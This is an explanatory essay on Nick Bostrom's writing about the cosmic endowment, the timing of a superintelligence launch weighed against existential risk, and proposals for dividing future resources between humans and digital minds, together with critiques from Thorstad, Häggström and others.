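# Nick Bostrom on utopia, the cosmic endowment and satisfying many values after superintelligence

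## The works, the terms and the size of the cosmic endowment

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher known for his work on the risks that could end human civilisation and on how good its future could be if it avoids them. He studied philosophy, physics, logic and computational neuroscience, earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics, taught at Yale and came to Oxford in 2003. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched large questions about humanity's prospects, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

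Bostrom wrote about the value of the future mainly in four works. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he asks how much potential good is lost for every year that humanity delays settling space. "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is a short fictional letter from a possible future to present-day humans about how good a life could become. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which they first drafted in 2020, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) ask what norms should hold in a society that humans share with minds running on computers. In the book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems. In a more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want the most powerful AI launched.

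Bostrom warns on his website against reading any one of these papers as his whole view. He says that many of them follow a particular set of assumptions to its conclusion, and that his overall opinions are more tentative. "Astronomical Waste" is a clear example of such a paper.

### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Such a system could outdo the best biologists at biology and the best diplomats at negotiation, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Superintelligence might quickly bring a civilisation to *technological maturity*, the state of having developed nearly all physically possible technologies. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines maturity by its results, as economic productivity and control over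 nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could halt ageing and send self-copying spacecraft to other galaxies, provided physics allows both.

An *existential risk* is one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A plague that killed everyone would count, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if billions of people lived under it.

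A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer and may be conscious or have interests that matter morally. The standard example is a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a person's brain in software. Nobody has built one, and philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 chapter, Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and add that on some theories a being can matter morally without consciousness.

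Two ethical positions recur in Bostrom's argument. *Total utilitarianism* holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, and that new happy lives add to the sum. On this view, a world of two billion happy people is better than a world of one billion equally happy people, even though the second billion would never have missed being born. A *person-affecting view* holds that outcomes matter for how existing people fare, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. On this view, curing a sick child does good, but conceiving another healthy child does not do the same kind of good. In 2003 Bostrom also counted people who will come to exist anyway, but in 2026 he counted only people already alive.

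The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Its size matters greatly to a total utilitarian because it limits how many good lives there can ever be.

### The 2003 estimate

Stars are pouring out energy that no one uses. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) sought a lower bound on the number of potential human lives lost as a result. An existing estimate, based on the rate at which entropy increases, put the loss in our galactic supercluster at 10⁴⁶ (a one followed by 46 zeros) or more potential lives per century. Bostrom set it aside because it holds only if a civilisation could put all of the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He based his own estimate on the number of stars and on computing power.

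The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups to which the Milky Way belongs, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took the computing power that engineers could draw from one star, using a planet-sized machine built by advanced nanotechnology, to be 10⁴² operations per second. His figure for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and he judged that a convincing simulated environment would add little to that. The calculation then runs:

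- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If each mind lives for about a century, each century of delay loses the 10³⁸ lives that the supercluster could have hosted in that time. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

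Bostrom took his figure for the computing power of a star from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury. We can check it against Landauer's principle, the rule that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At room temperature, the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. If each operation erased a single bit, Bradbury's machine would run at a hundred-thousandth of that limit, so the figure doesn't seem physically extravagant, though this doesn't show that anyone could build the machine.

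Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, not minds run on computers. It assumes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than the Earth's present population. At that rate, 10¹³ stars could hold 10²³ people at any one time. Dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives a loss of over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives for each second of delay. Bostrom says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

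### What the estimate takes for granted

The digital figure assumes that minds can run on computers, that settlers can reach the stars, that no other civilisation has claimed them, and that the resulting lives would be worth living. The biological estimate drops only the first assumption and is lower by a factor of 10¹⁵. Anyone who doubts that software can be conscious therefore has reason to use the biological estimate, which is still immense.

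In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the fullest case that the stars are within reach. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does and automate any task that can be performed. An acorn of about a gram is already a solar-powered device that builds a large structure and makes more acorns, so they settle on a self-copying machine of 30 grams. It would be launched from a fixed installation and carry rockets only to slow down on arrival. The probe would weigh about 35 tonnes and travel at half the speed of light with fission rockets, or weigh 5 kilograms and travel at 99 per cent of light speed with antimatter. Launching probes towards the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy.

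This argues only that known physics permits the journey, not that anyone could make it. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their weakest assumption is the fission rocket's efficiency, because a small shortfall would make the probe much heavier. Ord (2021) adds in *The Edges of Our Universe* that spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, and that such trips would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. The biological estimate therefore probably also depends on machines, which would travel ahead and raise the settlers at the destination.

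Bostrom limited his calculation to one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less confident anyone can be that no other civilisation will have got there first.

Bostrom treated it as a weak assumption that these lives would be worth living, since people commonly think present human lives are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. But this assumption matters more than the others, because an error about the quality of the lives would change the sign of the total, while an error about distance or rivals would only shrink it. 10³⁸ miserable lives would be a catastrophe. A reader commenting on a LessWrong page that reproduces Bostrom's later calculation also objects that his unit is a human-like individual, when digital beings might be copyable, nearly immortal or merged into swarms with no clear individuals. For such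 beings, "number of lives" may not measure anything. The objection doesn't affect the quantity of resources, but it makes the conversion into lives much less secure than it appears from the arithmetic.

### Larger counts since 2003

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based his estimate on everything that self-copying probes could reach before the expansion of space carries it away, instead of on the supercluster. Bostrom and colleagues later restated the result as between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. The lower figure is for probes travelling at half the speed of light, and the higher is for probes at 99 per cent of it.

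To estimate the number of possible biological lives, Bostrom assumed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or that settlers could make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. On these assumptions, 10²⁰ stars would have 10¹⁹ such planets, supporting 10²⁸ people at a time and, if each person lives a century, 10³⁵ lives in all. Bostrom thought this estimate far too low, since settlers could also live in rotating space habitats built from other matter.

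To estimate how many digital lives are possible, Bostrom imagined a shell of solar collectors around each star, powering computers with an energy efficiency close to the limit set by Landauer's principle. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the total as at least 10⁸⁵ operations over the life of the stars. Emulating one mind for a century takes about 10²⁷ operations, so the total is enough for 10⁵⁸ such lives.

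Most of the increase from 10³⁸ to 10⁵⁸ comes from a change in what is measured. The earlier number is a rate per century in one supercluster, while the later one is a total for all time. Of the twenty extra powers of ten, seven come from including more stars, and about eight come from counting a star's whole life, about ten billion years, instead of a single century. The remaining five or so reflect greater optimism about computers.

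Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. This "affectable universe" contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, or ten to a thousand times Bostrom's upper figure. *A Map of the Universe* independently estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of Ord's range. The table multiplies Ord's star counts by Bostrom's 2014 figure for lives per star.

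| Estimate | Region | Stars | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ | 10²³ per century | 10³⁸ per century |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Reachable by probes at up to 99% of light speed | up to 10²⁰ | 10³⁵ in total | 10⁵⁸ in total |
| Ord, 2021, with the 2014 yield per star | Reachable at light speed | 10²¹ to 10²³ | 10³⁶ to 10³⁸ in total | 10⁵⁹ to 10⁶¹ in total |

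Ord's figures are upper limits. The distance a craft can cover is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. A civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could therefore reach only a thousandth of the matter, and below about 0.2 per cent of light speed it might never leave the Milky Way. The calculation also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Under some rival accounts of dark energy, the number of reachable galaxies has no finite limit, and under others the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms.

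Other civilisations could reduce the figure. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have modelled "grabby" civilisations, which spread outwards and visibly change whatever they occupy. They argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that such expansion would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, because later on others would have taken the space in which a species like ours could arise. In their model, when a typical grabby civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. Because we see no such regions in the sky, they infer that grabby civilisations, if any exist, expand so fast that their light reaches us only shortly before they do.

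Losing a third to a half of the universe would at most halve Bostrom's total. The eventual loss would be greater, because neighbouring civilisations would keep expanding while our descendants did. One commenter on the LessWrong page guesses that the total should be divided by a thousand, which would reduce it from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁵. That reduction is small compared with the factor of 10²³ between the digital and biological totals of 2014. Whether minds can run on computers is therefore still the most important uncertainty about the size of the endowment, counted in lives.

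Ord's physics also changes the estimate of what delay destroys. Stars will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to release energy from matter in other ways, such as by dropping it into black holes, could make up for the starlight lost before it arrived. It might even gain by waiting, since computation needs less energy as the universe cools, though other physicists have questioned that idea. But it could not recover the galaxies that the expansion of space had carried out of range. Ord puts that loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of the volume within reach. Using the 2014 total, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁸ potential lives for each year of delay.

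## Delay against extinction risk, from 2003 to 2026

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argues that total utilitarians should not conclude that they ought to hurry, even if every year of delay destroys so many potential lives. That loss seems to give them an overwhelming reason to hurry, and he acknowledges that, by this reasoning, few charities could hope to do as much good as settling the supercluster even one second sooner.

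### Why safety outweighs speed for a total utilitarian

The argument is that a delay would lose only a tiny part of a very long future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the settled future would last a billion years and each year would be equally good, an extra 1 per cent chance of reaching it is worth 10 million years, so a total utilitarian should be willing to wait that long. The break-even delay is longer if civilisation might fail anyway. With only a 50 per cent chance of success, each year of delay loses half a year of expected good, so the break-even delay doubles to 20 million years. Ord estimates that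 cosmic expansion removes one part in five billion of the reachable volume each year, which would put the break-even delay at about 50 million years.

On the billion-year assumption, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by just one in 100 million. Bostrom concludes that the utilitarian goal of maximising expected well-being amounts in practice to "Minimize existential risk!"

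Bostrom thinks many people who aren't utilitarians must agree that the waste is enormous, including people who value noble character, meaningful relationships or beauty as well as happiness. This follows if their view adds up goods across people, without counting one person's welfare for less because many others are also happy, and doesn't discount the future. He says both conditions can be relaxed. Someone who values diversity might think that each extra billion people adds less of it, but would still agree if some other significant part of the good kept adding up.

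He also says that "some degree" of discounting is compatible with the conclusion, but the rate must be very small. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth only as much as the next hundred years would be without discounting, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay. Someone who discounts at that rate has to weigh speed against safety case by case.

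### Thorstad's objection

The 10-million-year figure also assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will last its billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in his papers on existential risk.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is r in every century, and that each century civilisation survives is worth v. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1−r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + …, which sums to v(1−r)/r. If someone removed this century's risk entirely but left later risks unchanged, the sum would rise to v/r, a gain of v regardless of the value of r.

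With a 20 per cent risk per century, for example, the expected future is worth four centuries, and making this century perfectly safe raises it to five, which is a large but not astronomical benefit. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v/r, a twentieth of a century, or five years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million years. The formula also implies that the higher the lasting risk is, the less each percentage point cut from this century's risk adds, which is awkward for people who think the world is very dangerous.

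The sum assumes that every century is equally good, but a civilisation spreading through space would presumably do better over time. If the second century were worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, removing this century's risk would add v/r, or 5v at a 20 per cent risk. A sudden jump from billions of lives to 10³⁸ would make the gain astronomical again, if civilisation had a reasonable chance of surviving until then.

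The usual reply is that the risk may be high only for a while. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk.

This reply depends on strong assumptions. For a one-percentage-point reduction in risk to be worth a 10-million-year delay, the later risk must fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. It must also fall soon. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries at 20 per cent risk each, making this century safe raises the chance of getting through from 64 to 80 per cent. If the period lasts twenty centuries, doing so raises the chance from about 1.2 to 1.4 per cent. Settling many star systems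 would protect against plagues and asteroids, but perhaps not against a hostile superintelligence that could travel just as far. The size of the cosmic endowment is not a reason to expect lasting safety, so anyone who relies on this reply needs a separate reason to expect it.

### What changes if only existing people count

In 2003 Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. If nobody then alive would live to use the resources of space, each person would lose an average of about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Across the six billion people then living, that is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. Under these assumptions, preventing extinction is one very important cause among several.

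Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to breakthroughs that would let some existing people survive long enough to benefit. Those people might gain billions of subjective years with greatly expanded mental powers. A 1 per cent chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million expected years, far more than the 40 years otherwise at stake. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

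The argument depends on whether extra resources would keep benefiting the same person. Bostrom admits that for people today the benefit of extra wealth falls quickly once their basic needs are met. But he assumes that future technology could turn resources into longer lives and larger minds, whose value need not level off. If it levelled off after a thousand years of life, a 1 per cent chance of a cosmic future would be worth only ten years, less than an ordinary remaining lifetime.

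### The launch-or-never model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops the person-affecting argument without relying on billions of years. Bostrom leaves out everything he considers arcane, including digital minds with moral status, and asks how launching superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people alive now. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

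The simplest version offers two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

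(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom gets the figure of 1,400 years by dividing one by a death rate, and he doesn't describe a medical way to achieve it. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and called the estimate theoretical. The choice within that range makes little difference, since even 1,200 years gives a limit of 96.7 per cent.

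Bostrom's general formula adds the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The 97 per cent limit comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would abolish ageing. If superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. With ageing abolished, doubling the quality of life raises the limit only from 97 to 98.6 per cent.

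### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for launching later, after more safety research. It assumes that the risk shrinks by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. His formula for the best date is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), where s is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, which makes s about 0.105. Under the rule, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, after 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died by then, but average life expectancy from the start would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

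Both very fast and very slow progress favour an earlier launch. If the risk halves every year, the best wait in this example is 3.9 years, because researchers soon finish most of the work. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay.

Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. He discounts future life by 3 per cent a year, assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and assumes that people value each further year of life somewhat less than the one before. The table shows the best delays when risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

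| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk left at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| And with life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| And with further years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

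Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries but barely changes the danger of dying soon. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

These results are less stable than they look in the table. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years when Bostrom adds discounting, then back to nothing when he doubles the quality of later life. Nobody knows the true rate of progress, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

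### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress varies. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it fully, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after that point and at 25 per cent for the next year, which together cut it by nearly half. The rate of decline then slows to 5 per cent a year, and eventually to 2 per cent.

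If the capability is five years away and today's risk is 50 per cent, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach the capability, they would do best to reach it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than measures. If studying the finished system taught researchers little, or if developers could not safely contain it during the pause, there would be much less reason to rush towards it.

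The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable do. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom says he is exploring one perspective and leaving the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", since policymakers may act on the results anyway. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom also leaves out consent, whereas Häggström would require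 a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, made similar points. One argued that existing people care about humanity's future, so a model that ignores this doesn't serve even them. The commenter added that earlier generations following such reasoning would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as his overall position. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it could be part of a fuller view, or one party in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than all possible future people. That may be true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

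Even a little concern for future generations makes a much longer wait worthwhile. Another commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 50 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. A total utilitarian who used the same figures and put other existential risks at 0.1 per cent a year would wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI was below 1 per cent. The 2003 and 2026 papers therefore differ mostly in whose lives they count.

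The 97 per cent figure provoked a different objection. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that the simple model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. This answers the charge that he recommends such a trade-off. But his later models also add up expected years of life regardless of whether a few people gain years while many lose theirs, so the objection also applies to them, at lower levels of risk.

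Other readers objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome, even though a tyrant with superintelligence could inflict something worse. They also objected that it neglects other ways of saving people now alive. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would justify a longer wait. But he doubted that either would help enough people soon, because longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

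### Bostrom on pausing AI

Bostrom says that his analysis of the best date doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or drive the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive afterwards. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban.

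Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most, so this would allow little extra time. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent or requiring oppressive enforcement. He sees a possible middle course in a limited agreement under which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. In his replies on LessWrong, he wrote that if there is a pause, it may be best for it to come as late as possible.

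Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also feels the harm of delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's model supports slowing down now only if today's systems are close enough to superintelligence for researchers to learn most of what they need from them. Otherwise, it supports moving quickly now and pausing later.

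## Dividing resources so that rival values each get most of what they want

A civilisation that launched superintelligence safely would still have to decide who got the cosmic endowment. Total utilitarians would want to use it to create as much happiness as possible, while most people would care more about how humans fared. Bostrom and Shulman argue that there may be enough for both groups to get nearly everything they want. The conflict is sharpest over digital minds, because some of them might gain far more than a human from the same resources.

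### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, which he called a "utility monster", in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. It would gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom avoid Nozick's term because they consider it potentially offensive.

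A *super-patient* is a being whose moral status is higher than a human's. If a super-patient and a human had equally painful headaches, the super-patient's headache would matter more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks such beings are possible, because the mental capacities that give humans their status could exist to a higher degree. Others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. The argument about resources requires only super-beneficiaries whose moral status at least equals ours, so it doesn't depend on whether super-patients are possible.

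Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could reach superhuman welfare. One is copying. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique for Arb Research, points out that large numbers don't make any single mind more efficient. But a government dividing a budget would face much the same problem, since a billion modest claims can add up to as much as one enormous one.

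Another route is subjective speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect humanlike digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would experience 1,000 years in each calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, but until speeds approach the limits of technology, doubling the spending would nearly double the amount of life.

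The more speculative route is hedonic range, the span from the worst possible pain to the greatest possible pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of the worst torture. Arb Research doubts this in its critique, arguing that every mind capable of pleasure may have the same maximum intensity. If so, this route would fail, but copying and speed would remain.

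Super-beneficiaries may not appear soon. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate of their share of total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind was 7.5 per cent. The mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. Doubters cited the technical difficulty of building them and the lack of any commercial reason to do so. Neither reason rules them out over the much longer periods that matter for the cosmic endowment.

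### Why equal treatment could leave humans with nothing

A simple utilitarian would give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of fairness lead in the same direction. Suppose a fund pays eight billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year each. If eight trillion digital minds joined on equal terms, everyone would get about $10, which might run a digital mind but couldn't keep a human alive. If the fund instead tried to do the most good per dollar, it would choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Digital minds would also hold nearly all the votes, so they would control taxes and property law.

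The Arb Research critique replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who don't receive them, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This answers the objection to unequal payments, but it doesn't protect the fund if the number of claimants can grow without limit.

Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on copying digital minds. They argue that societies would surely regulate reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Prospective parents might have to put up enough money to support each child, or obtain a permit. Someone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with all the copies. If such rules would be fair for humans with these powers, they may also be fair for digital minds.

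### The three policies

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways of dividing everything:

- (A) 100 per cent of resources to humans
- (B) 100 per cent to super-beneficiaries
- (C) 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. They suggest that for ordinary humans, C may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They therefore recommend making C more likely and both A and B less likely.

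They give four reasons for C. It hedges against moral error, since nobody knows which view is right. It reflects the variety of moral views people hold. It also makes sense as a bargain. If the two sides instead fought for everything, and losing was worth nothing, total utilitarians would do better under C unless their chance of winning exceeded 99.99 per cent, and ordinary humans would do better under C unless theirs exceeded 90 per cent. The fourth reason is realpolitik, since each side may have to live with the other's power, whatever it thinks of the other's morals.

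### Testing the 90 per cent figure

Shulman and Bostrom give no calculation for the 90 per cent, and the following illustrative test is not theirs. Suppose resources grow to 10²⁶ times what humanity has now, roughly the output of all the stars in the Virgo Supercluster divided by humanity's present energy use. Present wealth counts as zero and policy A as 100 per cent.

The result depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. On one common assumption, value grows with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Policy A provides 26 tenfold increases and C provides 22, which makes C about 85 per cent as good as A. If human values have a ceiling that a few planets' worth of wealth would nearly reach, C is almost 100 per cent as good. If human values are linear, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, C is 0.01 per cent as good.

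The 90 per cent figure is therefore reasonable for values that level off but far too high for others. Even on the logarithmic assumption, humans would need about 0.25 per cent of the resources to reach 90 per cent. With Bostrom's later count of 10²⁰ stars, resources would grow by a factor of about 10³³, and C would score 88 per cent.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that human values level off, because people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Someone with linear values would be indifferent. This is in tension with Bostrom's 2003 argument about existing people, which needed the value of longer lives and larger minds not to level off. He made both claims tentatively, so they aren't strictly inconsistent, but the more an enhanced person could gain from a galaxy, the more that person would lose under C. A human who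 moved into software and wanted as many subjective years as possible could also have nearly linear values.

### Minimum shares

In their *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum shares for humanity, and say the case for each is weaker than for the one before. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option to develop beyond present human limits. Each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. And present humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent, spread widely.

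Giving each of eight billion people a quadrillionth of the total would use only 0.0008 per cent of it. Yet if 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are within reach, each person would get between 1,000 and 100,000 stars. The table extends the earlier illustration to each share.

| Human share of resources | Score if value grows with the logarithm | Score if value has a low ceiling | Score if value is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
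| 0.0008% (a quadrillionth each) | 80% | nearly 100% | 0.0008% |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 85% | nearly 100% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 96% | nearly 100% | 10% |

If the human share rose from its level under policy C to 10 per cent, total utilitarians would lose about a tenth of what they want, while humans with logarithmic values would gain only 11 percentage points. The larger share matters most to people whose values never level off.

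Bostrom and Shulman would also set aside resources for the dead. The living might benefit them by carrying out their wishes, promoting their values or building replicas of them. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should very plausibly get more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, and possibly equal shares. Bostrom estimates elsewhere that about 5 per cent of all humans who ever lived are alive now, so equal shares would give the dead about 95 per cent. The two also propose helping animals, giving religious values some influence, and putting great weight on reducing suffering, especially severe suffering.

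Total utilitarians don't mind when or where happiness occurs, so their influence might mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future, leaving nearby resources for people who want them soon. Bostrom and Shulman offer all these proposals "very tentatively" and say they aren't ready to endorse them with confidence.

### Rival linear values

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine one such bargain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of their essay series *Better Futures*. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. Both groups would get very nearly the best future they could hope for, since the total utilitarians would give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies.

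This works because the value one group gets from more resources levels off. Suppose instead that two groups have linear values, and one wants to turn all matter into blissful minds and the other into shrines. If they split the universe equally, each gets 50 per cent of what it wants, which is also what each could expect from tossing a coin for everything. An agreement would spare them a fight but gain them little else.

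They could do better if the same resources served both aims. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work between linear values, because each side's most efficient use of resources is likely to be very specific. Closely related values can be harder to reconcile than distant ones. For example, no single act of worship satisfies two people who worship different gods, but either of them might easily strike a deal with an environmentalist.

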